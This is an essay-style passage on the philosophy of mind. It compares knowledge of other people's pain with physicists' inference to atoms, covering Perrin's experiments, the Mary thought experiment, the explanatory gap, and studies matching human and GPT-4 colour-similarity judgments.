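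Frankish largely agrees with Goff that there is no stable position between Dennett's view and Chalmers's. So does James Tartaglia, who argues in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?* that anyone who accepts physicalism must treat phenomenal consciousness as an illusion. He accepts that it is an illusion but still rejects physicalism.

If illusionists are right, Heil's version of the parity view is hard to defend, because he holds that an ache is both a real felt state and an ordinary brain state. Frankish asks physicalists what is left of a felt quality once they have denied that it is private, intrinsic and impossible to describe. If all that remains is a brain state that makes people judge that they have such a quality, then the physicalists' view is the same as illusionism.

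The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends the middle position. He says that scientists normally infer that two things are identical from correlations and partial explanations, rather than deducing it, and could identify felt qualities with brain states in the same way. Frankish replies that scientists also expect to understand how one thing could be the other, and that an explanation that omits the feeling itself leaves out too much. Goff similarly demands a deduction from the physical facts. The middle position is unstable only if these demands are fair, and Heil's comparison with tables is a reason to doubt that they are.

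## Whether other people's experiences are inferred in the way atoms are

Illusionists and their critics agree that people have toothaches, so a dentist who holds either view still has to work out which patients are in pain. Many philosophers think the dentist does this much as physicists discovered atoms, by asking what would explain their observations. If they are right, the parity view gains a good deal of support, because few people think atoms are specially hidden. But the dentist may also rely on knowing what pain is like, and physicists have no such knowledge of atoms.

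### Reasoning from one's own case

In 1865 the British philosopher John Stuart Mill asked how he could know that "the walking and speaking figures which I see and hear" had minds. He answered with an argument from analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Other people have bodies like his, and they behave in ways that he knows feelings cause in his own case. By the same reasoning, a dentist who once groaned and clutched a swollen jaw because it hurt can conclude that a patient who does the same is in pain.

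The usual objection is that this inference generalises from one case. Philosophy Talk compares it to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and inferring that two hundred similar cars on the freeway have one too. A. J. Ayer replied that each person has felt pain and groaned many times, and so has many cases to generalise from. But those cases all come from one person, so they are like two hundred looks into the same car, which would reveal nothing about the others.

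The philosopher Alec Hyslop gives a better reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that one case can be enough if it reveals a cause. A cook who finds that boiling sets one egg can expect it to set the next. Finding tissues in one car gives no such reason to expect them in another, because being a car doesn't cause it to contain tissues. Hyslop also thinks Mill picked the wrong cause. Inferring pain from a groan assumes that similar effects have similar causes, which is often false. It is safer to assume that similar causes have similar effects. If a certain state of the dentist's brain causes an ache, the same state should cause an ache in the patient.

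This is a clear improvement, but it only partly solves the original problem. The dentist's brain has thousands of features, and the dentist cannot tell from one person which of them an ache depends on. That matters little when the patient's brain is very similar to the dentist's, but it matters more when the brain is less similar, such as a horse's.

Another complaint is that nobody could check the conclusion, because the dentist cannot feel the patient's ache. Hyslop answers that scientists often accept hypotheses they cannot check directly. He and Frank Jackson also point out that anyone who could confirm the conclusion directly could equally refute it, so the possibility of checking would not make the argument stronger. They seem right, although an inference is not good just because nobody can check it.

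### Pain as an explanation

No solution to the problem has majority support among philosophers, but the most popular is arguably a different argument. The dentist should believe that the patient is in pain because pain best explains the patient's behaviour. Robert Pargetter defended this argument in 1984 by considering some alternatives, all of which he found implausible. God might be working other people like puppets, I might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or other people might have mental states quite unlike mine. Chalmers thinks the argument is about as good a solution as we will get.

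In *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*, McGinn describes a theory on which I infer other people's mental states from their behaviour "as I see meter readings and infer that atoms are the cause." If the theory were right, knowing other minds would not be distinctive, and doubts about them would be a special case of doubts about unobservable things in general.

The argument avoids generalising from one case. It could also justify believing that animals feel pain even if they behave quite differently from people, as long as pain explained their behaviour. But Andrew Melnyk objects that behaviour alone would never lead anyone to infer that pain hurts. A Martian who had never felt anything could explain a groan by supposing that tooth decay puts people into some inner state that makes them groan, without supposing that the state hurts. Melnyk concludes that the dentist must combine the explanation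 with knowledge gained from having been in pain.

McGinn rejects the comparison with atoms. He thinks we know other minds by knowing our own, and that nothing similar happens when physicists infer atoms. In his view, other minds are hidden "in a unique way, not merely as atoms are hidden." He calls his own account a version of the argument from analogy and accepts that the inference is shaky, since each of us has only our own mind to go on.

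In *Problems of Other Minds*, McGinn gives two more reasons why other minds are hard to know. Our senses pick up very little of what happens in other people's bodies, whereas a dog can smell fear. We also never perceive other minds as we do trees and tables. He concludes that the problem of other minds is "in a class by itself." But here he is comparing minds with ordinary objects. Our senses pick up even less of what atoms are doing, and we never perceive atoms either. So these two points do not distinguish minds from atoms, and McGinn's case that they differ depends on the role of self-knowledge.

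### Seeing that someone is in pain

Some philosophers deny that the dentist needs to infer anything. People often say they can just see that someone is in pain, and John McDowell thinks we should take this literally. Max Scheler similarly held that we are directly acquainted with people's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushes.

Fred Dretske claimed, more modestly, that we cannot see another person's anger but can see *that* the person is angry, just as we can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat. This counts as knowledge if the person would not look angry without being angry. He thought behaviour can be this reliable under the right conditions, such as when a wife looks at a husband she knows well.

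In *Amodal Mind-Perception*, Roelofs compares perceiving other people's feelings to perceiving a coffee cup. We see only the front of the cup but perceive it as having a back. Roelofs suggests that we similarly perceive feelings as the hidden side of what people's faces and voices show. This explains why we don't feel as though we are forming theories about our friends. We can turn a cup round to see its back, but Roelofs accepts that another person's mind always remains hidden.

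Dretske's view fits the parity view well. If seeing that the rod is hot counts as observing a fact about its heat, then a physicist who sees a flash on a screen can see that an electron has arrived, and a dentist who sees a patient wince can see that a tooth hurts. But both need to know beforehand what such signs mean. Hyslop doubts that anyone could show that a wince is a sign of pain without appealing at some point to their own experience. Dretske also thought that we presuppose that other people have minds at all, and cannot know it by looking.

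McDowell holds that a genuine wince expresses pain, so someone who sees it is seeing more than behaviour that could have occurred without pain. A person who is pretending only seems to express pain. McDowell accepts that the two can look the same, but thinks a dentist can still know that the patient is in pain when the wince is genuine. This may be a good account of what knowledge is, but it doesn't give an undecided dentist a way to find out whether a particular wince is genuine.

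### How atoms won acceptance

At the beginning of the 20th century, some scientists still doubted that atoms existed. Chemists knew that an oxygen molecule was 16 times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, but they could not determine from chemistry how heavy either one was. Jean Perrin explained in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), that the laws of chemistry would be the same if atoms were a billion times smaller.

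To calculate the mass of a molecule, physicists needed Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. The modern value is 6.022 × 10²³. Earlier estimates from the behaviour of gases ranged from 4 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ and depended on simplifying assumptions.

Perrin's *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (1910) describes experiments on Brownian movement, the endless jiggling of tiny grains in still water. Perrin made tiny spheres of about the same size from gamboge, a yellow resin used in watercolours, and left them in a layer of water a tenth of a millimetre deep. The spheres stayed spread through the water, thinning out with height as air does. In his most careful series, their number fell by about half every 30 micrometres.

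Oxygen at 0 °C thins out by half every 5 kilometres, about 167 million times the distance for the grains. If the grains behave like very large molecules, each must weigh about 167 million times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for the grain's buoyancy in water. Based on the grains' size and density, this adjusted weight is about 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. An oxygen molecule then weighs about 4.9 × 10⁻²³ grams, and the standard amount of oxygen, 32 grams, contains about 6.5 × 10²³ molecules. Perrin's own calculation, which allowed for the water being at 20 °C, gave 7.05 × 10²³.

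In the Nobel lecture, Perrin compared his results with those of other physicists who had used very different methods.

| Method | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) | Above the modern value by |
|---|---|---|
| How grains thin out with height | 6.8 | 13% |
| How far grains wander | 6.4 | 6% |
| How grains rotate | 6.5 | 8% |
| The blue of the sky | 6.5 | 8% |
| The cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 | 25% |
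| The electric charge on specks of dust | 6.1 | 1% |
| Radioactivity | 6.2 to 7.0 | 3% to 16% |

All these values are a little too high, but they still agree remarkably well. Nothing in chemistry had prevented the methods from giving answers thousands of times apart. If there were no molecules, it would be hard to explain why the colour of the sky and the movement of resin grains in water lead to nearly the same number. Perrin concluded that the reality of atoms, "which was doubted twenty years ago", could now be accepted. He added that perceiving molecules directly would still be a great step forward.

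The agreement could have failed. In the 19th century, a simple version of the theory that gases consist of moving molecules predicted that a gas's heat capacity at constant pressure would be about 1.67 times its heat capacity at constant volume, but experiments gave 1.4 (van Fraassen, 2008, *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*). James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, said that this overturned the whole hypothesis.

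### What agreement about pain would look like

Comparable evidence for a toothache would come from estimating its severity in several ways. The patient might rate it at seven out of ten. A researcher might estimate it from a brain scan, a dentist from the dose of anaesthetic needed to stop the groaning, and an economist from how much the patient would pay for earlier treatment. If all four estimates were near seven, and rose and fell with the ache, it would be hard to believe that the patient was making it up.

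Perrin had two advantages over these researchers. Avogadro's number is the same everywhere, so he could compare his measurements of resin with other people's measurements of the sky. An ache differs between patients and from one minute to the next, so all four methods would have to measure the same ache at about the same time. Perrin's methods were also more independent of one another. Researchers learn to interpret brain scans largely by comparing them with what people report, so agreement between the two would be less surprising. They could reduce this problem by calibrating each measure against the others.

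But Perrin's methods were not fully independent either. He had to assume that visible grains behave like large molecules, and he called this assumption only "sufficiently plausible" to be worth exploring. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks this is normal, because scientists can measure an unobservable quantity only by using a theory about it. So atoms and other people's aches may differ here only in degree.

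### Pain, pretence and zombies

A calculation can show which doubts the dentist's evidence removes. To compare two hypotheses, start with the odds on the first against the second. Then multiply by the probability of the evidence if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the first is true) / P(evidence if the second is true)

Suppose a dentist thinks a patient is equally likely to be in pain or pretending. The dentist taps the tooth without warning, and the patient flinches. If patients in pain flinch with probability 0.8 and pretenders with probability 0.1, the odds rise from even to 8 to 1 in favour of pain, a probability of about 89 per cent. A positive result from a second, equally good and independent test would raise the odds to 64 to 1.

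Now suppose the dentist wonders whether the patient is a zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie duplicate of a patient in pain would have the same decay and nerve signals, so it would also flinch with probability 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 0.8 gives 1, so the flinch doesn't change the odds. If the dentist initially thought the patient was a thousand times more likely to be in pain than to be a zombie, the odds would still be a thousand to one after the flinch. A brain scan wouldn't change them either, nor would any number of methods agreeing on seven out of ten, because a physical duplicate would produce the same results.

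So tests can give the dentist very good reasons to think a patient isn't pretending, but no reason to think the patient isn't a zombie. A physicalist who thinks an ache is a brain process can reply that zombies are impossible, since anything with the same brain process would have the ache. But the tests don't establish that an ache is a brain process either, because, as Goff pointed out, dualists and panpsychists expect the same scans and reports as physicalists do.

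### Behaving as if there were atoms

Physicists face the same problem with atoms. Suppose there are no atoms, but everything observable behaves exactly as if there were. Perrin's grains would still thin out with height, and measurements of the sky would still give nearly the same value for Avogadro's number as measurements of the specks of dust. This agreement is equally likely whether atoms exist or the world only behaves as if they do, so it cannot have changed the odds between the two hypotheses.

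Perrin's results counted heavily against the idea that matter is continuous, which gave no reason to expect the methods to agree. Similarly, the patient's flinch counts against pretence because pretenders seldom flinch. In both cases, the evidence can defeat a rival explanation that makes different predictions, but not one designed to make the same predictions. Anyone who doubts other people's pains only because no test could exclude zombies should therefore doubt atoms too. This strongly supports the parity view, at least for the dentist's evidence.

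Some philosophers accept a version of the doubt about atoms. Van Fraassen defends constructive empiricism, on which science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. A physicist who accepts atomic theory need only believe that it is right about grains, skies and spectrometers. Believing this is already a risk, because it covers observations that nobody has made yet. But believing in atoms is a bigger risk, and van Fraassen denies that someone who takes the smaller risk might as well take the bigger one.

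Bas van Fraassen holds that science does not require belief in atoms, but he does not say that such belief is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* also advises his followers not to argue from the existence of rival theories that fit the same observations because, as Gideon Rosen argues, this would prove too much. The observations made so far fit the hypothesis that atomic theory will always be empirically adequate, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that it has been adequate only up to now. If an equally good fit ruled out believing either hypothesis, physicists could not even believe that the theory would work tomorrow.

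Van Fraassen's objection to inferring the best explanation is a bigger problem for Pargetter. The best explanation anyone has thought of may be a bad one, because the true one may not have occurred to anyone. Bohr's theory of the hydrogen atom, for example, was successful, but physicists no longer think it is true. Pargetter's list of alternatives could also leave out the true explanation. But people who have groaned in pain know that pain is the right explanation of at least some groans, so the objection is less worrying for pain than for atoms.

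Van Fraassen also tells Perrin's story differently. He thinks Perrin's achievement was to complete a long effort to make every important quantity in the theory measurable, with different measurements giving the same values. On this reading, Perrin did not need to prove that molecules exist. He took their existence for granted, and often treated them as perfectly hard spheres, though other physicists already had reason to think they were not. Perrin himself noted that his results could be stated "without making any appeal to elements still invisible". If one formula gives Avogadro's number from the decay of radium and another gives it from the wandering of grains, setting the two equal leaves a law that mentions only measurable quantities. *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories (2020)*, which counts thirteen procedures in Perrin's argument, notes that philosophers still disagree about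 what the argument established.

Van Fraassen's attitude to atoms would be much stranger if applied to pain. A physicist who believes only that matter behaves as if there were atoms can do all the same experiments. But a dentist who believed only that patients behave as if they were in pain would lose the main reason for giving them an anaesthetic. Remaining undecided about pain therefore has practical consequences that remaining undecided about atoms does not, though this does not prove that patients are in pain, since we can want something to be true without having evidence for it.

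Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people can observe it without instruments, and pain does not clearly qualify. A dentist never sees or feels a patient's ache, and Heil denied that even the patient observes it.

### The one case that nobody infers

A dentist with toothache doesn't need to infer the ache, whereas physicists have to infer every atom they believe in. This is the same private evidence that remained after Goff's exchange with Michel about dinosaurs, and it makes the zombie hypothesis differ from the "as if" hypothesis. A physicist has no direct way to rule out that there are no atoms anywhere, but anyone in pain can rule out that nobody has experiences. That person is left with the narrower worry that everyone else is a zombie.

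Hyslop thinks that knowing our own experiences directly makes the belief in other minds better supported, and that an argument which leaves out one's own case is weaker. If a certain brain process causes aches in the dentist, and nature is uniform, it should cause aches in the patient too. To believe that patients are zombies, the dentist would have to suppose that the same process has different effects in different people. Physicists who doubt the "as if" hypothesis, that matter only behaves as if it were made of atoms, can appeal to simplicity, but they cannot generalise from even one atom known without inference.

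McGinn, by contrast, thinks that having to rely on our own case makes our beliefs about other minds less secure than our beliefs about atoms. Feelings might be connected with behaviour differently in other people, and if a mind worked by entirely different rules from ours, we could never know what was in it. Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, rejected the starting assumption that people learn what pain is from their own case.

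For human patients, Hyslop's view seems more convincing than McGinn's. The dentist and the patient have similar bodies, and it would be odd if only the dentist felt aches. But this argument weakens as the other creature becomes less like the dentist, while physicists can test atomic theory on any materials they choose. Perrin changed the resin, the liquid, the size of the grains and the temperature, and kept getting about the same number. The dentist can compare many aches under many conditions, but knows only one person's aches without inference.

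## Whether a full description leaves something out only in the case of experience

A dentist who is unsure what a patient feels may just need more information. But suppose a dentist who had never been in pain learned every physical fact about a patient with a toothache. Some philosophers think this dentist still wouldn't know how the toothache feels. They also think experience is the only case like this, because a complete physical description of anything else in nature would include everything there is to know about it.

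### Mary leaves her room

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, gives the best-known argument for this view. He imagines a brilliant scientist called Mary who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision on a black-and-white television. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that she lives in a future in which scientists have discovered every physical fact, including what causes what. Mary learns all these facts. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument runs as follows:

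1. Before leaving the room, Mary has all the physical information about what happens when people see colours.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something about the world and about people's visual experience of it.
3. So she did not have all the information before.
4. So some information is not physical, and physicalism is false.

Jackson thinks a similar argument would work for pain. He also tells a story about a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. Fred sees two colours, as different as yellow and blue. Scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain without learning what the extra colour is like. Jackson then imagines that after Fred's death, surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. People would say that someone could at last find out what Fred had been seeing, and Jackson concludes that nobody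 knew everything about Fred before the transplant.

In this story, people can learn about Fred's experience without being Fred. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a physical description leaves something out, not that one person's experience is closed to another. People can learn what is missing by having a similar experience, as a dentist who has had toothache already has.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, which Jackson finds "just obvious". But nobody has known all the physical facts about anything, so it is hard to be sure what Mary could work out from them. According to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine, the question has produced more than a thousand published papers. Jackson later became a physicalist.

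Some physicalists say that Mary gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red, but doesn't learn a fact. She probably does gain an ability, but she also seems able to think something that could be true or false, namely that tomatoes have looked like *this* to other people all along.

### A scientist who knows the molecule

A mineralogist who knew every physical fact about the molecule in the pebble would still not be a molecule. So Mary's situation may not seem special, because she too knows all about a state without being in it.

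Jackson replies that Fred knows both how the extra colour differs from ordinary red and that he himself is seeing it. Nobody else could know the second fact in the way Fred does, because nobody else is Fred. Jackson thinks physicalists and their opponents should both accept this. He objects only that nobody can learn from the physical facts what the colour is like.

The question, then, is whether the mineralogist is missing a fact about the molecule. If the mineralogist could do something like leaving Mary's room, by shrinking to the size of an atom and watching the molecule vibrate, they would learn how it looks to a tiny observer. But this is a fact about the observer's experience, and the molecule would do exactly what the mineralogist had predicted. When Mary leaves her room, however, she seems to learn something about the people she had been studying.

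This is a difference between the two cases, unless the molecule has a nature that physics leaves out, as Russell thought. If it does, the mineralogist's description is incomplete too, and shrinking would not help to complete it. The mineralogist would then be worse off than Mary, who can learn what her description leaves out just by looking at a tomato.

### How liquidity follows from molecules

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) introduced the term "explanatory gap" for a related problem. He compares the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are nerve fibres that philosophers often use to stand for whatever physical process goes with pain. Levine thinks the claim about heat leaves out nothing crucial, but the claim about pain doesn't explain why pain feels the way it does.

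Chalmers makes a similar contrast in terms of what follows from what. He holds that the facts about ordinary things such as liquids follow logically from the facts about their smallest parts, but that the facts about experience do not follow from the facts about brains. For the water in the pebble, a rough version of the derivation goes like this:

1. A liquid keeps nearly the same volume, but flows to fit its container.
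2. Water molecules attract their neighbours. Pulling one out of the liquid takes roughly ten times the energy with which molecules typically move about at room temperature, so few escape at any moment.
3. Molecules repel one another strongly when something squeezes them closer together. So the water neither flies apart nor shrinks much, and it keeps nearly the same volume.
4. The bonds between neighbouring molecules break and re-form about every trillionth of a second. A gentle push therefore makes the molecules slip past one another, and nothing pulls them back to their old places. So the water flows.
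5. The water keeps nearly the same volume and flows, so it is a liquid.

Physicists would need much more detail, but of the same kind, to work out how fast the water flows. Once someone has followed the steps, it makes no sense to ask why molecules that behave like this are also liquid.

The same method works for part of what people mean by a toothache. An ache warns of damage and makes the patient groan, and neuroscientists could explain this by tracing signals from the tooth to the brain and on to the muscles. But an ache also hurts, and no step in this explanation shows why. Levine thinks that nothing about C-fibres makes them fit the feeling of pain better than some other feeling. He can just as easily imagine the brain process that goes with seeing red going with the experience of seeing green.

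The derivation works for water because being liquid, like being alive, is a matter of what something does. It does not explain why water feels wet, but Levine and Chalmers both treat such questions as part of the problem of experience.

Something other than heat could feel hot, but whatever feels like pain is pain. The American philosopher Saul Kripke took this as a reason to deny that pain is a physical process. Levine thinks it shows only that people don't understand how pain could be a physical process, and he does not conclude that physicalism is false.

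Even so, the gap would limit what people could find out. Levine imagines aliens who behave as if they are in pain but have a hydraulic nervous system with "D-valves" instead of C-fibres. The aliens feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they do if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. Levine can't see what evidence would show which definition is right.

### Do scientists need such derivations?

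Many philosophers reply that scientists seldom derive anything in this way. *The Problem of Consciousness*, by Papineau, points out that 19th-century scientists identified salt with sodium chloride because the two always occurred together and had some of the same causes and effects. Although the physics needed to deduce that sodium chloride is white and dissolves in water came more than a century later, the scientists were not left wondering why sodium chloride gives rise to salt.

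Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, writes that philosophers of science usually judge an explanation by whether it lets people predict and control something, and less by whether it feels satisfying. For example, snowflakes have six sides because of the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule, and this explanation is right even though it will not satisfy a four-year-old. By the same standard, neuroscientists could explain toothache if they could predict exactly when it throbs and reliably stop it.

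Mckilliam thinks this point is important but says it "sidesteps" the problem. Scientists rarely write out full derivations, but in cases other than experience, facts about larger things do seem to follow from facts about their parts. Facts about experience do not seem to follow from facts about the brain, whether or not anyone uses the word "explanation".

There does seem to be a difference between a derivation that nobody has bothered to finish and one that nobody knows how to continue. Physicists who want a better derivation of how water flows know what kind of facts to look for, but it is hard to say what further fact about nerves would let us derive that pain hurts. However, this difficulty reflects what people can think of now, and it does not prove that no such derivation exists.

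### Two routes to one event

People once gave Venus two names, the morning star and the evening star, because they did not realise they were seeing the same planet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, Feigl thought that words for experiences and words for brain processes are related in the same way. In his view, people have two kinds of evidence for a single event and mistake it for two.

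In Feigl's example, a doctor about to lance his abscess says, "This will hurt." Only Feigl can directly check whether it does, but he sees no reason to doubt that he and the doctor are talking about the same pain. With the autocerebroscope, an imaginary device that Tye also describes, a patient could observe their own brain activity while having an experience. Feigl thinks this would be the most direct way to learn which brain states go with which experiences.

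In 1958, before Jackson wrote about Mary, Feigl imagined a Martian with no emotions who could predict everything people would do and say at a ceremony for the war dead. He thought the Martian would lack only the feelings and the ability to label a feeling on the basis of having it. In his view, having an experience is not in itself knowledge. Feigl could therefore say that Mary gains a new experience and a new way to label it, but does not discover another event.

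The comparison with Venus has a weakness. Astronomers can use the planet's position to explain why it looks different in the morning and in the evening, but Feigl has not explained why a brain process involving nerve signals should also hurt, even if it and the ache are one event. Kripke's point about pain also applies here, because Venus differs from how it looks, while an ache does not seem to differ from how it feels.

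Feigl treated feelings as the part of reality we know most immediately, rather than trying to explain them away. He thought scientists describe reality only indirectly, which brings him close to Russell. He believed that a feeling and its brain process are one event instead of two because that is simpler. Preferring the simpler view is reasonable, but neither the autocerebroscope nor Goff's brain scans could confirm it.

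### Concepts that come from experience

Papineau accepts that Mary gains something new, but thinks it is a concept. People can think of pain as a certain kind of brain activity or in terms of how it feels. Philosophers call the second kind of concept a phenomenal concept, and normally only people who have had an experience can have a phenomenal concept of it. On this view, Mary already knew about the physical state that is the experience of red, and seeing a tomato gives her another way to think about it. She couldn't have derived the experience from the physical facts because her new concept doesn't include anything about what the state does.

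In Papineau's view, this doesn't explain why people find consciousness so puzzling. Nobody could deduce from physics that Cary Grant was Archie Leach, but once people know it, they don't think anything is left to explain. Papineau suggests that people are puzzled because almost everyone, including Papineau, finds it nearly impossible to believe that feelings are brain states. Even many physicalists say that the brain "gives rise to" feelings, though no one would say that sodium chloride gives rise to salt. If people could fully accept that an ache is a brain state, they would stop asking why the two go together.

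But people might instead find this hard to believe because it is false, so Papineau needs a separate argument for physicalism. He argues from the scientific finding that physical events, including the body's movements, have physical causes. If an ache makes a patient groan, the simplest conclusion is that the ache is one of those physical causes.

Defenders of revelation object that if an ache were physical, people who felt it would notice this. Papineau replies that people often have an experience while they are thinking about it, so it seems to them that nothing about it could be hidden. But introspection is a natural process, and no other natural process is guaranteed to reveal everything about a thing. This is a good reply to the claim that introspection reveals an ache's whole nature, but it is less effective against Goff's view that introspection reveals only part of it.

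In *Cognitive Architecture and the Epistemic Gap*, Fazekas (2011) tries to explain Mary's ignorance without special concepts. He imagines an ornithologist who has never seen a day-old chick but has read what chicks look like. The ornithologist can picture one by combining familiar parts, such as legs, feathers and the colour yellow. Mary can't picture red this way, because the experience of red has no simpler parts to combine.

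This plausibly explains why Mary cannot imagine red, but not why seeing red feels like anything. The signal in a burglar alarm may have no simpler parts either, and nobody supposes that the alarm has experiences. Fazekas also says that the brain state that now responds to red could have had another state's role instead. If so, knowing a state's role would not be enough to identify the state, so even a physicalist should expect a description of that role to leave something out.

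### Does an identity need an explanation?

In *The Why of Consciousness*, Hardcastle imagines a "water-mysterian" who accepts everything chemists say about water but still asks why water is H₂O and not something else. Hardcastle thinks there is nothing useful to say to this person. Water is H₂O, and nothing makes a thing identical with itself. In the same way, if scientists found that consciousness is a certain kind of brain activity, it would be a mistake to ask why that activity is conscious.

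Hardcastle is right about identities in general. Once someone knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, they can ask why he used two names, but not why he was the same man. The difficulty is showing that an ache and a brain process are identical. Deriving liquidity helps to show that water is H₂O, because it explains how H₂O could do everything that water does. Hardcastle admits that the water-mysterian seems silly because people know so much about how molecules behave, and that they may not yet know as much about consciousness.

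Hardcastle and Levine both think it would be odd to find an unexplained basic fact about something as complicated as a brain. Physicists accept some facts without explanation, such as how strong gravity is, but these are facts about the most basic features of the universe. Hardcastle concludes that the connection between brains and experience must be an identity, which needs no explanation, while Levine concludes that physicalists need an explanation and don't have one. Hardcastle sees little hope of settling the matter by argument and suggests that the two sides might agree to disagree.

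### Why nobody finds an ache in a brain

Thomas Clark's *Locating Consciousness* (2019) explains the gap by comparing experiences with numbers and concepts. Clark points out that people use numbers to count cats but never come across the numbers themselves, and that nobody will find the concept of a car among the millions of cars on the roads. He suggests that, in general, people do not find the things they use to represent the world among the things they represent. He thinks experiences also represent the world. If so, a visitor who finds no perceptions in Leibniz's mill is like a driver who finds no concepts on the road.

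Clark considers an objection about face-recognition software. Engineers might be able to point to the computer states that represent Tony Blair's face, and this seems like finding a representation's content in the world. Clark replies that nothing inside the computer looks like Blair. The engineers see only the processing, and they know what it represents because the program puts the right name on photographs.

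This answers part of the objection, but the engineers can still find out what the program represents, and anyone can check their conclusion. Numbers and concepts are public too, since anyone can count to seven. So Clark's comparison may explain why no one finds an ache by looking inside a brain, but it does not explain why only the patient can feel the ache. Clark says that an experience exists only for the system that has it, so he rejects the view that experiences are brain states, because anyone could observe a brain state. Heil would reply that a neuroscientist might observe an ache without having it.

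Clark also leaves open why only some systems that represent the world have experiences. A thermometer represents the temperature, and presumably feels nothing.

### Matching colours without their names

Even if no description could tell Mary how red looks, people can describe how colours resemble one another. Most people would say that red looks more like pink than like green. Researchers can therefore ask whether different people's colour experiences form the same pattern of resemblances. They cannot rely on colour names for this, because someone to whom tomatoes looked green would still have learned to call them red.

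Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, found a way to compare the patterns without using names. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, and each person judged at most 162 of them. The researchers therefore combined the answers of 128 people with typical vision into a map in which similar colours lie close together, and made another map from the answers of 128 different people. A computer then matched the colours on the two maps using only the distances within each, much as one could match two maps of the same country with the town names erased.

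The researchers then checked the pairings and repeated the process with 20 random selections of people. On average, the computer paired 51 per cent of the colours correctly, compared with 1.1 per cent by chance. The right colour was among its top three matches 83 per cent of the time and its top five 94 per cent of the time. But it could not match the maps of colour-blind people with those of people with typical vision.

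Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a related study in which children's judgments of colour similarity were close to those of adults, even though children's understanding and use of colour names change a lot as they grow up. This makes it less likely that the pattern simply comes from learning the names. However, Kawakita and colleagues compared groups, and two groups could match even if some people in them saw colours unusually. According to the University of Tokyo, the team plans to compare individuals next.

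Brain recordings provide similar evidence. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that Michael Bannert and his colleague Bartels recorded brain activity in 15 people who were looking at reds, greens and yellows. They could then use a person's brain activity to predict which colour that person was looking at. Bartels says this does not tell anyone how it feels to see red.

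Matching maps don't prove that two people have the same experiences either. Suppose there were only four colours, with red, yellow, green and blue at the corners of a square, in that order. If someone's experiences of red and green were swapped, and those of yellow and blue were too, all the distances would stay the same. The real pattern is less symmetrical, or the computer could not have matched so many colours, so the experiments do count against simple swaps like this one. But someone might have experiences unlike anyone else's that still resembled one another in the same pattern, just as Newman's objection allows very different things to have the same structure. Kawakita and colleagues accept that a match is necessary for two people's experiences to be the same, but does not prove that they are.

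Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reported an earlier experiment in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024). They gave the same task to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, which received the colours only as written codes. They also used two standard formulas to calculate how much the colours differ, and compared each set of answers with those of people with typical vision.

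| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 5.4% |
| LAB formula | 4.3% |
| Chance | 1.1% |

GPT-4's score is not directly comparable with the 51 per cent for two groups of people, because the researchers used more people's answers for each map in this experiment. But the score does show that a system can reproduce the human pattern without seeing any colours. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen argues that this does not mean language models have conscious colour experiences. If they do not, having the pattern is not enough for having the experience.

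Someone could reply that the look of red is nothing more than its place in the pattern. If so, Mary could have learned everything about it in her room by studying all 4,371 comparisons on her black-and-white television. Anyone who thinks she would still learn something from seeing the tomato must deny that the pattern is all there is to seeing red.

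## Whether the barrier could be crossed, and whether physics has others like it

Even if no description can tell Mary how red looks, joining her brain to that of someone looking at a tomato might show her. Nobody has tried this, but twins in Canada were born with a link between their brains, and each seems to feel some of what happens to the other. Whether such a link could give one person access to another's experience depends partly on whether experience has to be private, or is private only because brains happen to be separate.

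### Does experience have to be private?

Nobody can be someone else, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could perceive someone else's ache. In *Explaining Mental Privacy*, McGinn uses "private" to mean that people cannot perceive other minds with their senses, however well they infer what those minds contain. He thinks this could have turned out to be false. A child doesn't find it obvious that her parents can't see her thoughts, and they could persuade her that they can. Adults can't be certain that their thoughts are hidden either, since they might be "surrounded by demigods" who see everything they think.

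This doesn't show that privacy is an accident. For all anyone once knew, water could have turned out not to be H₂O, yet many philosophers think that water could not have been anything else. McGinn stays agnostic about whether privacy is necessary in this sense, but gives two reasons to doubt it. A patient is aware of the ache, so it is possible to be aware of aches. Aches also have effects, so some creature might have evolved a sense that responds to them.

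He imagines aliens who perceive one another's minds and call Earth "the planet of the blind". They offer humans an operation, and those who accept wake up with vivid perceptions of how other people feel, though they don't exactly feel other people's pain. A dualist could object, as with Heil's neuroscientist, that the new sense detects only brain activity, but people say they see tomatoes even though their eyes detect only light.

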